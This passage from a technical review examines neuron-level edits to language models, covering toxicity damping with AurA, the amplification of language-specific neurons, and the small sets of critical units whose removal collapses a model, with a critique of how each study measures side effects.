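where $F$ measures how sensitive the output is to that neuron. Halving a neuron then costs a quarter as much as zeroing it. If the drop in toxicity is proportional to $1-\alpha$, halving two equally useful neurons achieves as much as zeroing one, at half the cost. This assumes that the neurons don't interact and that zeroing still counts as a small edit, which may not hold for thousands of neurons at once.

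Unlike zeroing, the damping used by Suau and colleagues can slightly activate neurons on text where they were nearly silent, because it multiplies the value before the non-linear function, not the activation itself. In GPT-2, which uses GELU, a neuron with an input of −3 has an activation of −0.004. Halving the input to −1.5 changes the activation to −0.100, whereas zeroing the neuron changes it only to 0.

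### AurA: damping each neuron by its own score

Constant damping requires a search for both $k$ and $\alpha$, and the best values differ between models. AurA, short for AUROC adaptation, avoids the search by calculating a factor for each neuron $m$ that scores above 0.5:

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2(\text{AUROC}_m - 0.5) = 2(1 - \text{AUROC}_m)$$

All other neurons stay as they are. The example neuron above, with an AUROC of 5/6, gets a factor of 1/3, so a value of 3 becomes 1. A neuron that scores 0.52 gets a factor of 0.96 and hardly changes. The strongest detectors in these models had factors of about 0.2 to 0.3, which correspond to scores of 0.85 to 0.9. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by its factor has the same effect, so a developer can store the edit permanently in the model without adding computation when it runs. The stored edit applies to both toxic and non-toxic text.

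The table compares zeroing and AurA on four models. Accuracy is the average over five common-sense and general-knowledge tests, without worked examples in the prompt. For zeroing, Suau and colleagues tried different values of $k$ and reported the one with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity by less than 2. The zeroing rows therefore exclude any larger increase in perplexity.

| Model | Edit | Neurons edited | Wikipedia perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Toxicity |
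|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | none | 0 | 29.07 | 38.9 | 0.382 |
| | zeroing | 10,000 | 28.90 | 38.8 | 0.348 |
| | AurA | 99,042 | 28.11 | 38.9 | 0.289 |
| Falcon-7B | none | 0 | 9.00 | 50.4 | 0.382 |
| | zeroing | 2,000 | 8.99 | 50.7 | 0.346 |
| | AurA | 205,311 | 9.52 | 48.0 | 0.180 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | none | 0 | 5.98 | 52.9 | 0.379 |
| | zeroing | 40,961 | 7.92 | 48.9 | 0.131 |
| | AurA | 211,338 | 7.96 | 53.1 | 0.218 |
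| Mistral-7B | none | 0 | 6.24 | 57.3 | 0.380 |
| | zeroing | 20,192 | 6.78 | 56.9 | 0.103 |
| | AurA | 238,786 | 6.96 | 57.2 | 0.173 |

Damping neurons doesn't always work better than zeroing them. On GPT2-XL and Falcon-7B, AurA removed much more toxicity than zeroing. On Llama-2, zeroing removed more but lowered accuracy by four points. On Mistral, zeroing gave lower toxicity and lower perplexity than AurA, and the best constant scaling factor was 0, which is the same as zeroing. Suau and colleagues suggest that the different feed-forward design of Llama-2 and Mistral may be the reason, but they leave the question open.

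These models date from 2019 to 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. However, Wu and colleagues found in 2026 that AurA still roughly halved toxicity on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and reduced its general capability by 1.5 points.

### How much of the change is a side effect?

Removing a rare behaviour should cost far less than forcing one. As with a forced concept, the ideal edit only filters the original model's texts, here by discarding the toxic ones. If a share $p(c)$ of the original's texts is toxic, the divergence of this ideal from the original is

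$$\ln\frac{1}{1-p(c)}$$

which is 0.11 nats per text if a tenth of the texts are toxic, compared with 2.3 nats for forcing an equally common concept into every text. The ideal model would also make every non-toxic text slightly more probable, so its perplexity on clean Wikipedia prose would fall by a tiny amount.

By this standard, AurA has a clear side effect on Llama-2. Perplexity rises from 5.98 to 7.96, which is 0.29 nats per token, or 29 nats over a 100-token passage, where the ideal change is close to zero. The figures for Mistral and Falcon-7B are 0.11 and 0.06 nats per token. GPT2-XL improves by 3.4 nats per 100 tokens, which is more than removing toxicity can explain, so the edit also seems to have shifted the model towards encyclopaedic prose.

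Suau and colleagues also had human raters compare continuations with and without AurA for 100 prompts per model. On average, the raters found AurA's version less toxic in 35% of comparisons and more toxic in 14%. They found it less coherent with the prompt in 32% and more coherent in 14%. For Llama-2, the coherence figures were 50% and 7%, while for GPT2-XL they were about equal. Of the four models in the table, those with a larger rise in perplexity also lost more coherence. Half of the prompts were toxic, and a polite continuation of an abusive opening can read as a change of subject, so some of this loss may be inseparable from the intended effect. Llama-2's average accuracy rose slightly under AurA, so accuracy alone would not have revealed its loss of coherence.

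The accuracy averages also combine opposite changes on individual tests. On Falcon-7B, AurA lowered the score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 38.2% to 22.7%, but raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 34.3% to 39.7%. Suau and colleagues traced part of the TriviaQA loss to longer answers. The original model answered "Baltimore" when asked where the Orioles baseball team comes from, while the edited model gave the same answer in a full sentence, which the exact-match scoring marked wrong. Accepting such answers reduced the loss from 15.5 points to about 9. They conclude that the test underestimates AurA. But answering in full sentences is also a change in the output distribution unrelated to toxicity, and the remaining loss of about 9 points is unexplained.

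Suau and colleagues also measured perplexity on toxic comments, where it should rise. On Mistral, it rose from 168 to 299, or 0.58 nats per token, about five times the change on Wikipedia, so the edit is selective to some degree. But the toxic texts are informal comments and the neutral texts are encyclopaedia articles, so part of the difference could come from damage to how the model handles informal writing in general. Suau and colleagues don't report perplexity on Jigsaw's non-toxic comments, which would have helped separate the effect on toxic text from the effect on informal text.

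### An independent rerun

In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) repeated all three edits and found worse side effects. On Llama-2, zeroing raised Wikipedia perplexity from 6.23 to about 43,500, constant damping raised it to 742, and AurA raised it to 19.3, more than twice the figure that Suau and colleagues report. On Mistral, perplexity with AurA was 8.26. The zeroing and constant damping results look as if they came from editing every neuron that scored above 0.5 rather than a tuned number of neurons, which would make the comparison unfair to both methods.

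The rerun also shows that a toxicity score means little without a measure of quality. Zeroing reduced Llama-2's toxicity to 0%, but in the sample that Shaik and colleagues print, the zeroed model's output is a string of random characters, which contains nothing toxic for a classifier to flag.

Shaik and colleagues argue that the whole approach confuses neurons that detect toxicity with those that produce it. They say that turning down detectors damages the model's ability to recognise toxic text and does not reliably stop it from writing such text. Their alternative, EigenShift, edits the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores, weakening the directions that are most active just before a toxic token. On Llama-2, it left perplexity at 9.84, much better than AurA's 19.3, but removed slightly less toxicity. On Mistral, it removed more toxicity than AurA, but its perplexity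 was higher, at 9.89. These results give their argument mixed support, because EigenShift changes both how it chooses what to edit and where it edits, and either change could explain the differences.

### Is the edit still sparse?

Depending on the model, AurA edits 23% to 31% of the neurons that Suau and colleagues examined, far more than the handful of units in the clamping experiments.

Many of these neurons probably have no connection to toxicity. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, an unrelated neuron's score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.014, so half of all unrelated neurons would score above the threshold by chance. But only about a quarter of all neurons do, so most peak higher on the non-toxic comments. Length could be one reason, because a maximum over more tokens tends to be higher. If the non-toxic comments are longer, nearly every neuron's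 score will be too low.

Shaik and colleagues call the 0.5 threshold far too permissive. In a Mistral model, they found that 23.0% of neurons score above 0.50 but only 9.5% score above 0.55. This criticism applies more to zeroing and constant damping than to AurA, because AurA keeps 90% of the signal from a neuron that scores 0.55. More than half of the neurons that AurA edits in such a model lose less than a tenth of their signal. *SGM* (2025), which applies AurA's formula to models that process images as well as text, nevertheless edits only neurons above a stricter cut-off.

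The edit is broad even if we don't count the barely damped neurons. If the same shares hold for the Mistral model that Suau and colleagues used, about 99,000 neurons lose more than a tenth of their signal, roughly five times as many as their best zeroing edit removed.

In MPT-7B, 170,256 neurons score above 0.5. Zeroing all of them raised perplexity from 5.98 to more than 1,000, and so did damping them all by the best constant factor. AurA edited the same neurons but raised perplexity by only 0.34, so the damage must also depend on how far an edit moves each neuron, not just on how many neurons it changes.

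## Switching language-specific neurons on and off

The toxicity experiments couldn't separate damage to toxic writing from damage to informal writing, because the toxic and neutral texts also differed in style. Languages allow a cleaner test because every text has a known language, and FLORES, a collection of the same sentences translated into about 200 languages, keeps the subject matter fixed. A researcher edits the neurons of language A, measures the loss on A and on every other language, and repeats this for each language. The results form a grid, with a row for each text language and a column for each language whose neurons were edited. If switching off a language's neurons affects only that language, the loss changes only on the diagonal of the grid.

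### A single French neuron

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, editing one neuron at a time. They trained classifiers to recognise the language of a passage from a single neuron in Pythia, a family of open models. They found neurons that fire almost only on French, then set one of them to zero on every text. The loss on French rose by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

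The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller, so one neuron's effect was roughly proportional to its share of the total. This may be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only two models.

Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is hard to prove a neuron responds only to French. The French neuron also fires on French names in text written in other languages, and a random sample of text would probably miss any rarer triggers.

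*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) sets German-detecting neurons to their average activation on English text rather than to zero, so that later layers receive roughly the signal they would get from English text.

### Finding the neurons of a language

Later studies edit groups of neurons, and many find them with a score that Tianyi Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Let $r_{j,k}$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $j$ has an activation above zero. The score is

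$$H_j = -\sum_k q_{j,k} \ln q_{j,k}, \qquad q_{j,k} = \frac{r_{j,k}}{\sum_l r_{j,l}}$$

A neuron that is active on 60% of Indonesian tokens and 3% of tokens in each of two other languages scores 0.37. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages scores $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The method discards neurons that are not often active in any language, keeps the 1% with the lowest scores, and assigns each to the languages in which it is often active.

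The alternative to LAPE is to select neurons by AUROC, as in the toxicity study, using how well each neuron's activation separates sentences in the target language from sentences in other languages. AUROC can select a neuron that is active in every language but more strongly in one, which LAPE would reject.

### Amplifying them

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, switched on LAPE neurons for 18 languages in six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For their main edit, they averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of each sentence in the target language and clamped the neuron to the highest of these averages. The GPT-2 clamp used an average of peak activations, so this clamp is weaker for neurons that fire only occasionally.

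Researchers first tested whether the edit makes an answer in the target language more probable relative to the same answer in the language of the prompt. On average, it did so more than 90% of the time, but this figure counts any relative increase, however small. For example, given the prompt "Madrid is the capital city of", the unedited model gives "Spain" a probability of 76.2%. Amplifying the French neurons lowers this to 30.5%, but "Spain" is still the most probable token. The first token of "Espagne" rises only from about 160th place to about 40th, so its probability is at most 2%. Most of the probability that "Spain" lost must have gone to other tokens. Some of these may be French articles, which normally come before "Espagne".

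Rahmanisa and colleagues measured perplexity on FLORES text in each language while amplifying each language's neurons in turn. Self-intervention, which amplifies the neurons of the text's own language, slightly lowered perplexity for most languages. Cross-intervention, which amplifies another language's neurons, tended to raise it. Similarity between languages didn't reliably predict the effect. For example, amplifying French neurons could lower perplexity on English text, but amplifying the neurons of Indonesian or Malay, which are closely related, did not lower perplexity on text in the other.

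The average changes in accuracy for the same grid, in percentage points, are as follows. In XWinograd, the model picks the noun that a pronoun refers to. In XCOPA, it picks the more plausible cause or effect. Include-lite consists of exam questions.

| Model | XWinograd, self | XWinograd, cross | XCOPA, self | XCOPA, cross | Include-lite, self | Include-lite, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
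| SeaLLMs3 7B | +1.27 | −6.71 | −0.44 | −5.49 | +0.38 | −0.11 |
| SeaLLMs3 1.5B | −0.76 | −6.83 | −0.18 | −3.18 | +1.02 | +0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.03 | −7.19 | −0.22 | −5.98 | +0.26 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.17 | −3.38 | −0.04 | −1.69 | +0.16 | −0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.29 | −5.46 | +0.13 | −2.24 | +0.87 | −0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.15 | −3.38 | +0.07 | −1.43 | +0.25 | −1.03 |

Perplexity rose more in the smaller models, and Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest this is because smaller models concentrate language identity in fewer places. A simpler explanation is that more neurons were edited in the smaller models. In 53 of the 54 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, LAPE selected more neurons in the smaller one, even though it has fewer in total. For Vietnamese, it selected 214 neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 52 in Gemma 2 9B.

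Accuracy mostly shows the opposite pattern, falling more in the larger models, but small models start closer to chance, so their accuracy has less room to fall. On XCOPA, where guessing scores 50%, the unedited Qwen2.5 0.5B averages about 55% and the unedited 7B model about 63%.

Rahmanisa and colleagues also amplified "baseline" neurons, which are active on every sentence of a language and often shared with other languages. In cross-intervention, this raised perplexity much more than amplifying LAPE neurons did, and in self-intervention it barely lowered perplexity. It also damaged translation. In SeaLLMs3 1.5B, the score for English to French fell from 23.6 to 0.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. They conclude that specific neurons work better than unspecific ones. But in the three small models where they ran this comparison, the baseline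 sets contain roughly 9 to 140 times as many neurons as the LAPE sets, so the number of neurons alone could explain the damage.

### A new default language and a worse model

Not every off-diagonal change in this grid is a side effect, because a model that now prefers French must give Indonesian texts lower probability. To separate the two, one can write the unedited model as a mixture of languages:

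$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, p_k(x)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of texts that the model writes in language $k$ without a prompt, and $p_k$ is its distribution over texts in that language. An edit that only shifted the default language would change the shares but not any $p_k$. The log-probability of a text in language $k$ would then change by $\ln(\pi_k'/\pi_k)$, regardless of the text's length. If Indonesian's share fell from 2% to 0.02%, the log-probability of each Indonesian text would fall by 4.6 nats. That is 0.15 nats per token for a 30-token sentence, but only 0.009 for a 500-token article.

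Amplifying the French neurons in SeaLLMs3 7B made it translate into French by default. When the prompt asked for a translation without naming the language, amplification raised the BLEU score for French from 0.3 to 25.0, most of the way to the 30.5 that the unedited model scored when the prompt named French. Amplification didn't help when the prompt already named French, and the score was then 29.1.

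In *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used AUROC to choose neurons for English, German, French, Spanish and Japanese in three multilingual models, then clamped them to their mean value on text in the target language. To measure the effect on each model's default language, they generated 2,048 sentences from the start-of-text marker alone and ran a language detector on the output. The target language became more common in almost every case, except in Aya-8B, where clamping English neurons made English less common. Sundar and colleagues think that English is already this model's default and that any such edit pushes the model away from its normal state.

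They also measured perplexity on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia in the target language, and it rose with the number of clamped neurons. The change of default raised the target language's share $\pi_k$, which on its own could only lower perplexity on text in that language. So the clamp must also have damaged $p_k$, the model's knowledge of how to write that language.

This also helps explain why perplexity rose here but improved slightly when Rahmanisa and colleagues tested self-intervention. If the model initially gives French a 5% probability, making it certain of French raises the log-probability of a French text by about 3 nats. Over a 30-token sentence, that would lower perplexity by about 10%, enough to hide some damage. The gain nearly disappears on Wikipedia, because the model predicts most tokens from a long stretch of earlier text that already makes the language obvious. The two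 studies also chose different neurons, and Sundar and colleagues often used more of them, in sets of 100 to 5,000.

Cross-intervention lowered the models' scores on XWinograd and XCOPA by up to 7 points, and by the same reasoning these losses are side effects. Both answer options are in the same language, so a change in a model's default language multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the test takes the more probable option as the answer, as is usual, this change can't affect the choice, so something else must have caused the losses.

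An edit for one language can also change how the model represents all the others. Sundar and colleagues averaged the last layer's vectors over each sentence to get an embedding, and compared embeddings across 22 languages. In Aya-8B, the edit reduced the average cosine distance between languages from 0.72 to 0.19. This side effect made it easier to match a sentence with its translation, even between two languages that the edit did not target. Setting the same number of random neurons to the same values made matching worse in two of the three models and mostly had no effect in the third, so the improvement depends on which neurons the edit changes.

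### Language or script?

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested what LAPE neurons respond to by converting Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters, running LAPE again and comparing the two sets of neurons. For most languages, the shared neurons made up less than 30% of at least one set. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the sets much less, with a typical overlap of about 60% in Llama-3-8B. Most of these neurons therefore seem to respond more to the script than to grammar or an abstract representation of the language.

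Poor comprehension of romanised text may explain some of the difference for Hindi, but Llama-3-8B does understand romanised Russian. It translated romanised Russian into English almost as well as ordinary Russian, scoring 0.67 against 0.75 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. For Hindi, it scored 0.42 on romanised text and 0.72 on ordinary text.

Verma and colleagues then edited the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. On English text, they replaced the activations of English neurons with their averages on Hindi text, and did the reverse on Hindi text. As a control, they edited the same number of random neurons. The table shows perplexity after the edit divided by perplexity before it.

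| Text | Neurons edited | Ratio | Ratio, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | selected with both native and romanised text | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| English | selected with native text only | 1.50 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | selected with both native and romanised text | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Hindi | selected with native text only | 0.31 | 0.97 |

The script-bound neurons had much larger effects than those that survived romanisation. Verma and colleagues found that the edited model had often switched from Hindi to fluent English, so the fall in perplexity to 0.31 times its original value may not mean that its Hindi improved. The switch can explain the fall only if perplexity was measured on text that the edited model wrote itself, since a model that has switched to English should predict a fixed Hindi text worse. In Llama-3-8B, the same edit multiplied perplexity by 7.7.

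When Verma and colleagues zeroed the Hindi neurons that had survived word shuffling, the model sometimes began a word in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and finished it in Latin letters. Random edits of the same size did not cause this.

The random controls were less reliable in Gemma-2-2B, where zeroing random neurons cut perplexity on English to 0.31 of its normal value in one case and tripled it on Chinese in another. The controls matched the number of neurons but not the size of the change, so it's hard to tell how much of the targeted effect in that model is related to language.

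### The label decides what counts as a side effect

Which effects count as side effects depends on how the neurons are labelled. Suppose someone zeroes a set of "Hindi" neurons that in fact respond to Devanagari, a script Marathi also uses. The model's loss on Marathi text would probably rise as well. This damage is a side effect if the neurons are labelled "Hindi", but if they are labelled "Devanagari" it is the intended result, and any damage to romanised Hindi would be the side effect. A grid that tests each language only in its usual script couldn't detect damage to romanised Hindi.

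Some neurons lost their English label when text in the other languages was romanised, even though the English text stayed the same. LAPE had selected these neurons partly because few other languages in the sample used Latin letters, so their label depended on which languages and scripts English was compared with.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing the activations of LAPE's English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with their average on other languages caused no measurable damage to English. The edit would have looked confined to English, but only because it did almost nothing. LAPE counts only how often an activation is positive, so it misses neurons whose values differ between languages while staying negative. The study's own method compares the full distributions of activations and selects neurons whose distributions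 for one group of languages overlap little with those for the rest. Editing the English neurons it found raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3.

The same study found almost no neurons specific to Chinese. About 93% of the neurons it linked to Chinese were also linked to other languages, mainly Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. Editing the 232 neurons linked only to these two languages raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

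The study scores containment by dividing the average damage on the target languages by the average damage on the others. Suppose the five languages other than Chinese and Japanese each lost 0.02. The score would be about 7 (1.24 divided by 0.17) with the label "Chinese" and 54 (1.08 divided by 0.02) with the label "Chinese and Japanese".

One remedy is to label neurons by the effect of editing them. *CRANE* (2026) masks equal numbers of neurons and checks whether the target language is harmed more than the others. This approach still requires test texts that separate the possible labels. Language and culture are also hard to separate, since much Japanese text is about Japan. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed language neurons and culture neurons separately and found that this mainly harmed the targeted language or culture, while zeroing random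 neurons had a negligible effect.

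## Critical neurons whose removal breaks the whole model

Zeroing random neurons usually has so little effect that the toxicity and language studies could use it as a baseline, but removing certain small sets of units can break a model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found 3 to 45 units that raise perplexity at least tenfold when removed together. In 13 of the models, perplexity rises more than a thousandfold.

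### The search

The method uses one 30-token passage from Wikipedia and has two stages:

1. Add random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens, run the model, and record how far each unit's activation moves from its normal value. Repeat this 100 times and rank the units by their average absolute change.
2. Zero the top unit, then the top two, then the top three, measuring perplexity each time. Stop when it reaches ten times its original value.

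The ranking favours units with very large activations, because a unit with a value in the thousands can easily change by more than an ordinary unit's entire value.

Qin and colleagues count each output coordinate of a layer's components as a neuron. Most of the critical neurons are outputs of the down-projection, the matrix that turns the activations of a layer's feed-forward neurons into the vector added to the residual stream. Each of these outputs is one coordinate of the sum $\sum_j a_j v_j$, so zeroing it removes what all the feed-forward neurons in that layer add to that coordinate.

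The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for seven of the models.

| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1.48 × 10⁶ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.86 | 22,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
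| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

A model that guessed uniformly among Llama 3's 128,256 tokens would have a perplexity of 128,256. The edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct's perplexity is more than ten times that, so it must be confidently predicting wrong tokens. Its loss rises by 11.8 nats per token, about 40 times the rise that AurA caused in Llama-2. Three edited models of about 70 billion parameters scored zero on seven benchmarks, and two of them answered simple questions with rows of backslashes.

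The severity of the collapse varies by model. With 45 units zeroed, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still predicted text far better than chance, and zeroing 1,000 units did not raise its perplexity a hundredfold.

### The capital of France

Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France while zeroing its three critical units one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one unit zeroed and 0.46 with two, which still made it the most probable token. With all three zeroed, its probability fell to 0.000005, and 30,697 tokens ranked above it. Zeroing only two units would have suggested that the intervention somewhat lowers the probability of the right answer without changing the answer.

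Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units in two smaller models. The ranges below cover all combinations of each size.

| Units zeroed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| all four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

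Zeroing all four units in the 1B model gives a perplexity of nearly 1.6 million, which single-unit tests would have missed completely. If the four individual effects on the loss simply added up, the perplexity would be 19.6. Testing every pair and adding the pairwise interactions raises the prediction only to 23.4.

Testing all joint effects is impossible, since even 1,000 candidate units form about 41 billion sets of four. Random controls don't help much either, because a random 1% of units has about a one in 100 million chance of including four particular ones. Even so, some random draws are much worse than others. Qin and colleagues zeroed 1,000 random units in the up-projection, one of the matrices that feed the neurons. Over 100 trials, the 1B model's perplexity averaged 113, with a standard deviation of 191. Reporting only the average of the random runs would hide this variation.

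### Why so much depends on a few coordinates

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described activations in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than the rest. LLaMA2-7B has at most four, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 (standard deviation 141), while the typical magnitude in the same layer is about 0.2.

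Setting these massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy almost unchanged. The model therefore depends on these activations being present, even though they carry almost no information about the text. Zeroing a massive activation is a much larger change than zeroing a mostly silent neuron, so the average is the safe replacement.

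In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced the massive activations to individual parameters. In Llama-7B, one weight in an early down-projection connects feed-forward neuron 7003 to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream. Setting this "super weight" to zero raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211, whereas removing the 7,000 next-largest weights raised it only to 6.08. Zeroing the super weight also shifted probability towards common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the edited model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

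The super weights that Yu and colleagues list for Llama-2's 7B and 13B versions feed coordinates 2533 and 4743, where Sun, Chen and colleagues had already found massive activations. Super weights are parameters rather than units, but zeroing neuron 7003 in Llama-7B would delete the same contribution as removing that model's super weight, so zeroing this one ordinary feed-forward neuron should be enough to break the model. The massive activation explains only part of the damage, since restoring it after removing the super weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

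What the model does with these constants is clearer from Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early layers add the huge values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and one or a few late layers add values of the opposite sign that cancel them. In between, each layer normalises the vector before using it:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

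where $d$ is the number of coordinates. On a token with massive activations, the length $\lVert h \rVert$ is so large that all the other coordinates shrink almost to nothing. The token then looks nearly the same to later layers whatever word it stands for. Many attention heads use it as a sink, a default place to put attention that no other token attracts. In LLaMA3 8B, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the first token, and the sinks disappeared throughout the network.

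Normalisation could also explain why the collapse is sudden. For example, a token's vector might have 4,096 coordinates, with two spikes at 2,557 and −1,507 and the rest with a typical size of 0.5. After normalisation, an ordinary coordinate has a size of about 0.01. Zeroing the larger spike raises this only to 0.02, because the other spike still dominates the vector's length. Zeroing both raises it to 1, and the normalised vector, which had been nearly the same for every word, now depends on the word.

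Qin and colleagues did not test this account, but one of their experiments fits it well. They multiplied the seven critical units of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by different factors.

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 |
| 1 (no edit) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| −5 | 189 |

Reversing the sign of a unit moves it twice as far as zeroing it, yet does far less damage. This is expected if the units matter largely because their size dominates the normalisation. The table also shows a threshold between scaling factors of 0.5 and 0.3. Halving the units does less than a hundredth of the damage, in nats, that zeroing them does, whereas the small-edit formula predicts a quarter.

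Qin and colleagues argue that numerical or normalisation problems do not explain the collapse. Their results barely change between 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which rules out rounding errors. Their evidence on normalisation is weaker. They report that RMSNorm values changed by exactly zero on average, but RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before any learned scaling, so measuring that length could not have detected a change. They also saw the collapse when they removed normalisation from one layer at a time, but normalisation remained in the other layers.

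Models differ in how many units must be removed before they collapse. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), removing the largest coordinate from LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by diffusion rather than one token after another, reduced its output to a repetitive loop. The same edit to Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly. LLaDA's largest coordinate is up to five times the size of the next, while Llama's top five are similar in size, so the other four can still make up most of the vector's length when one is removed.

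### Large values that hardly matter

A large value doesn't by itself make a unit critical. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates dominate the cosine similarity between token vectors in the last layers of the language models GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average close to zero. But when they zeroed the dominant coordinates in the final layer, the output changed negligibly, as measured by KL divergence.

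This result is compatible with the later ones. No attention heads remain after the final layer to use a constant. Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed each coordinate by setting its scale and shift in the normalisation step to zero. The large value had already entered the divisor, so their test could not show the effect of leaving that value out of the normalisation. They removed coordinates one at a time, so they could not have found an effect that requires removing several together.

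### Can one find these units and leave them alone?

There is good evidence that critical units are rare enough to list and exclude before choosing what to edit. Yu and colleagues find super weights in a single run of the model and have published the coordinates for common models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) found that the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in OLMo-1B on all 1,000 text samples they checked. Such lists also still apply after further training. Qin and colleagues found seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and when they zeroed the same units in an earlier base model, Llama-3-70B, its perplexity rose from 4.35 to 33 million.

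Finding the critical weights requires looking at activations. Subramanian and colleagues broke all five models in which they removed the weights listed by Yu and colleagues. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone, and this had no measurable effect.

A perplexity threshold can also miss critical units. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for "keystone neurons", units that are among the most active in their part of the network on four very different prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Zeroing 126 of them in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.74 to 19.53. That is an increase of 0.22 nats per token, smaller than the increase AurA caused in Llama-2, which kept its accuracy. The search by Qin and colleagues would not have stopped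 after removing these neurons, because perplexity was still far below ten times its starting value.

Replacing a critical unit's activation with its average can also break the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues held 90 keystone neurons at their average values while the model generated text, and accuracy again fell to zero. This result may differ from that of Sun, Chen and colleagues because they restored a few activation values on particular tokens, whereas Ji and colleagues fixed each neuron at one value for every generated token.

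An exclusion list protects against the known ways to break a model. The selected units still need testing together, because units that seem harmless individually can interact, and later layers can compensate for one missing unit but not necessarily for several. The tests should include both a measure of the output distribution and some generated answers.

Changing the architecture might remove part of the problem. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. One variant reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 10.0. They did not check whether zeroing a few units still breaks that model.

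### Would a search for a concept select them?

Methods that choose units by concept will probably mostly avoid critical neurons. A unit with nearly the same value on every text can't be used to separate toxic comments from polite ones, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5. Likewise, the entropy score used to find language neurons should rule out a unit that is equally active in every language.

Under AurA, a critical unit that scored 0.6 by chance would keep 80% of its value, and reducing a critical unit by that much was harmless in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Zeroing would remove the unit's value entirely, which may partly explain why zeroing every unit that scored above 0.5 broke MPT-7B, a model that also has massive activations. But this deleted a quarter of all units, which could be enough on its own to break the model.

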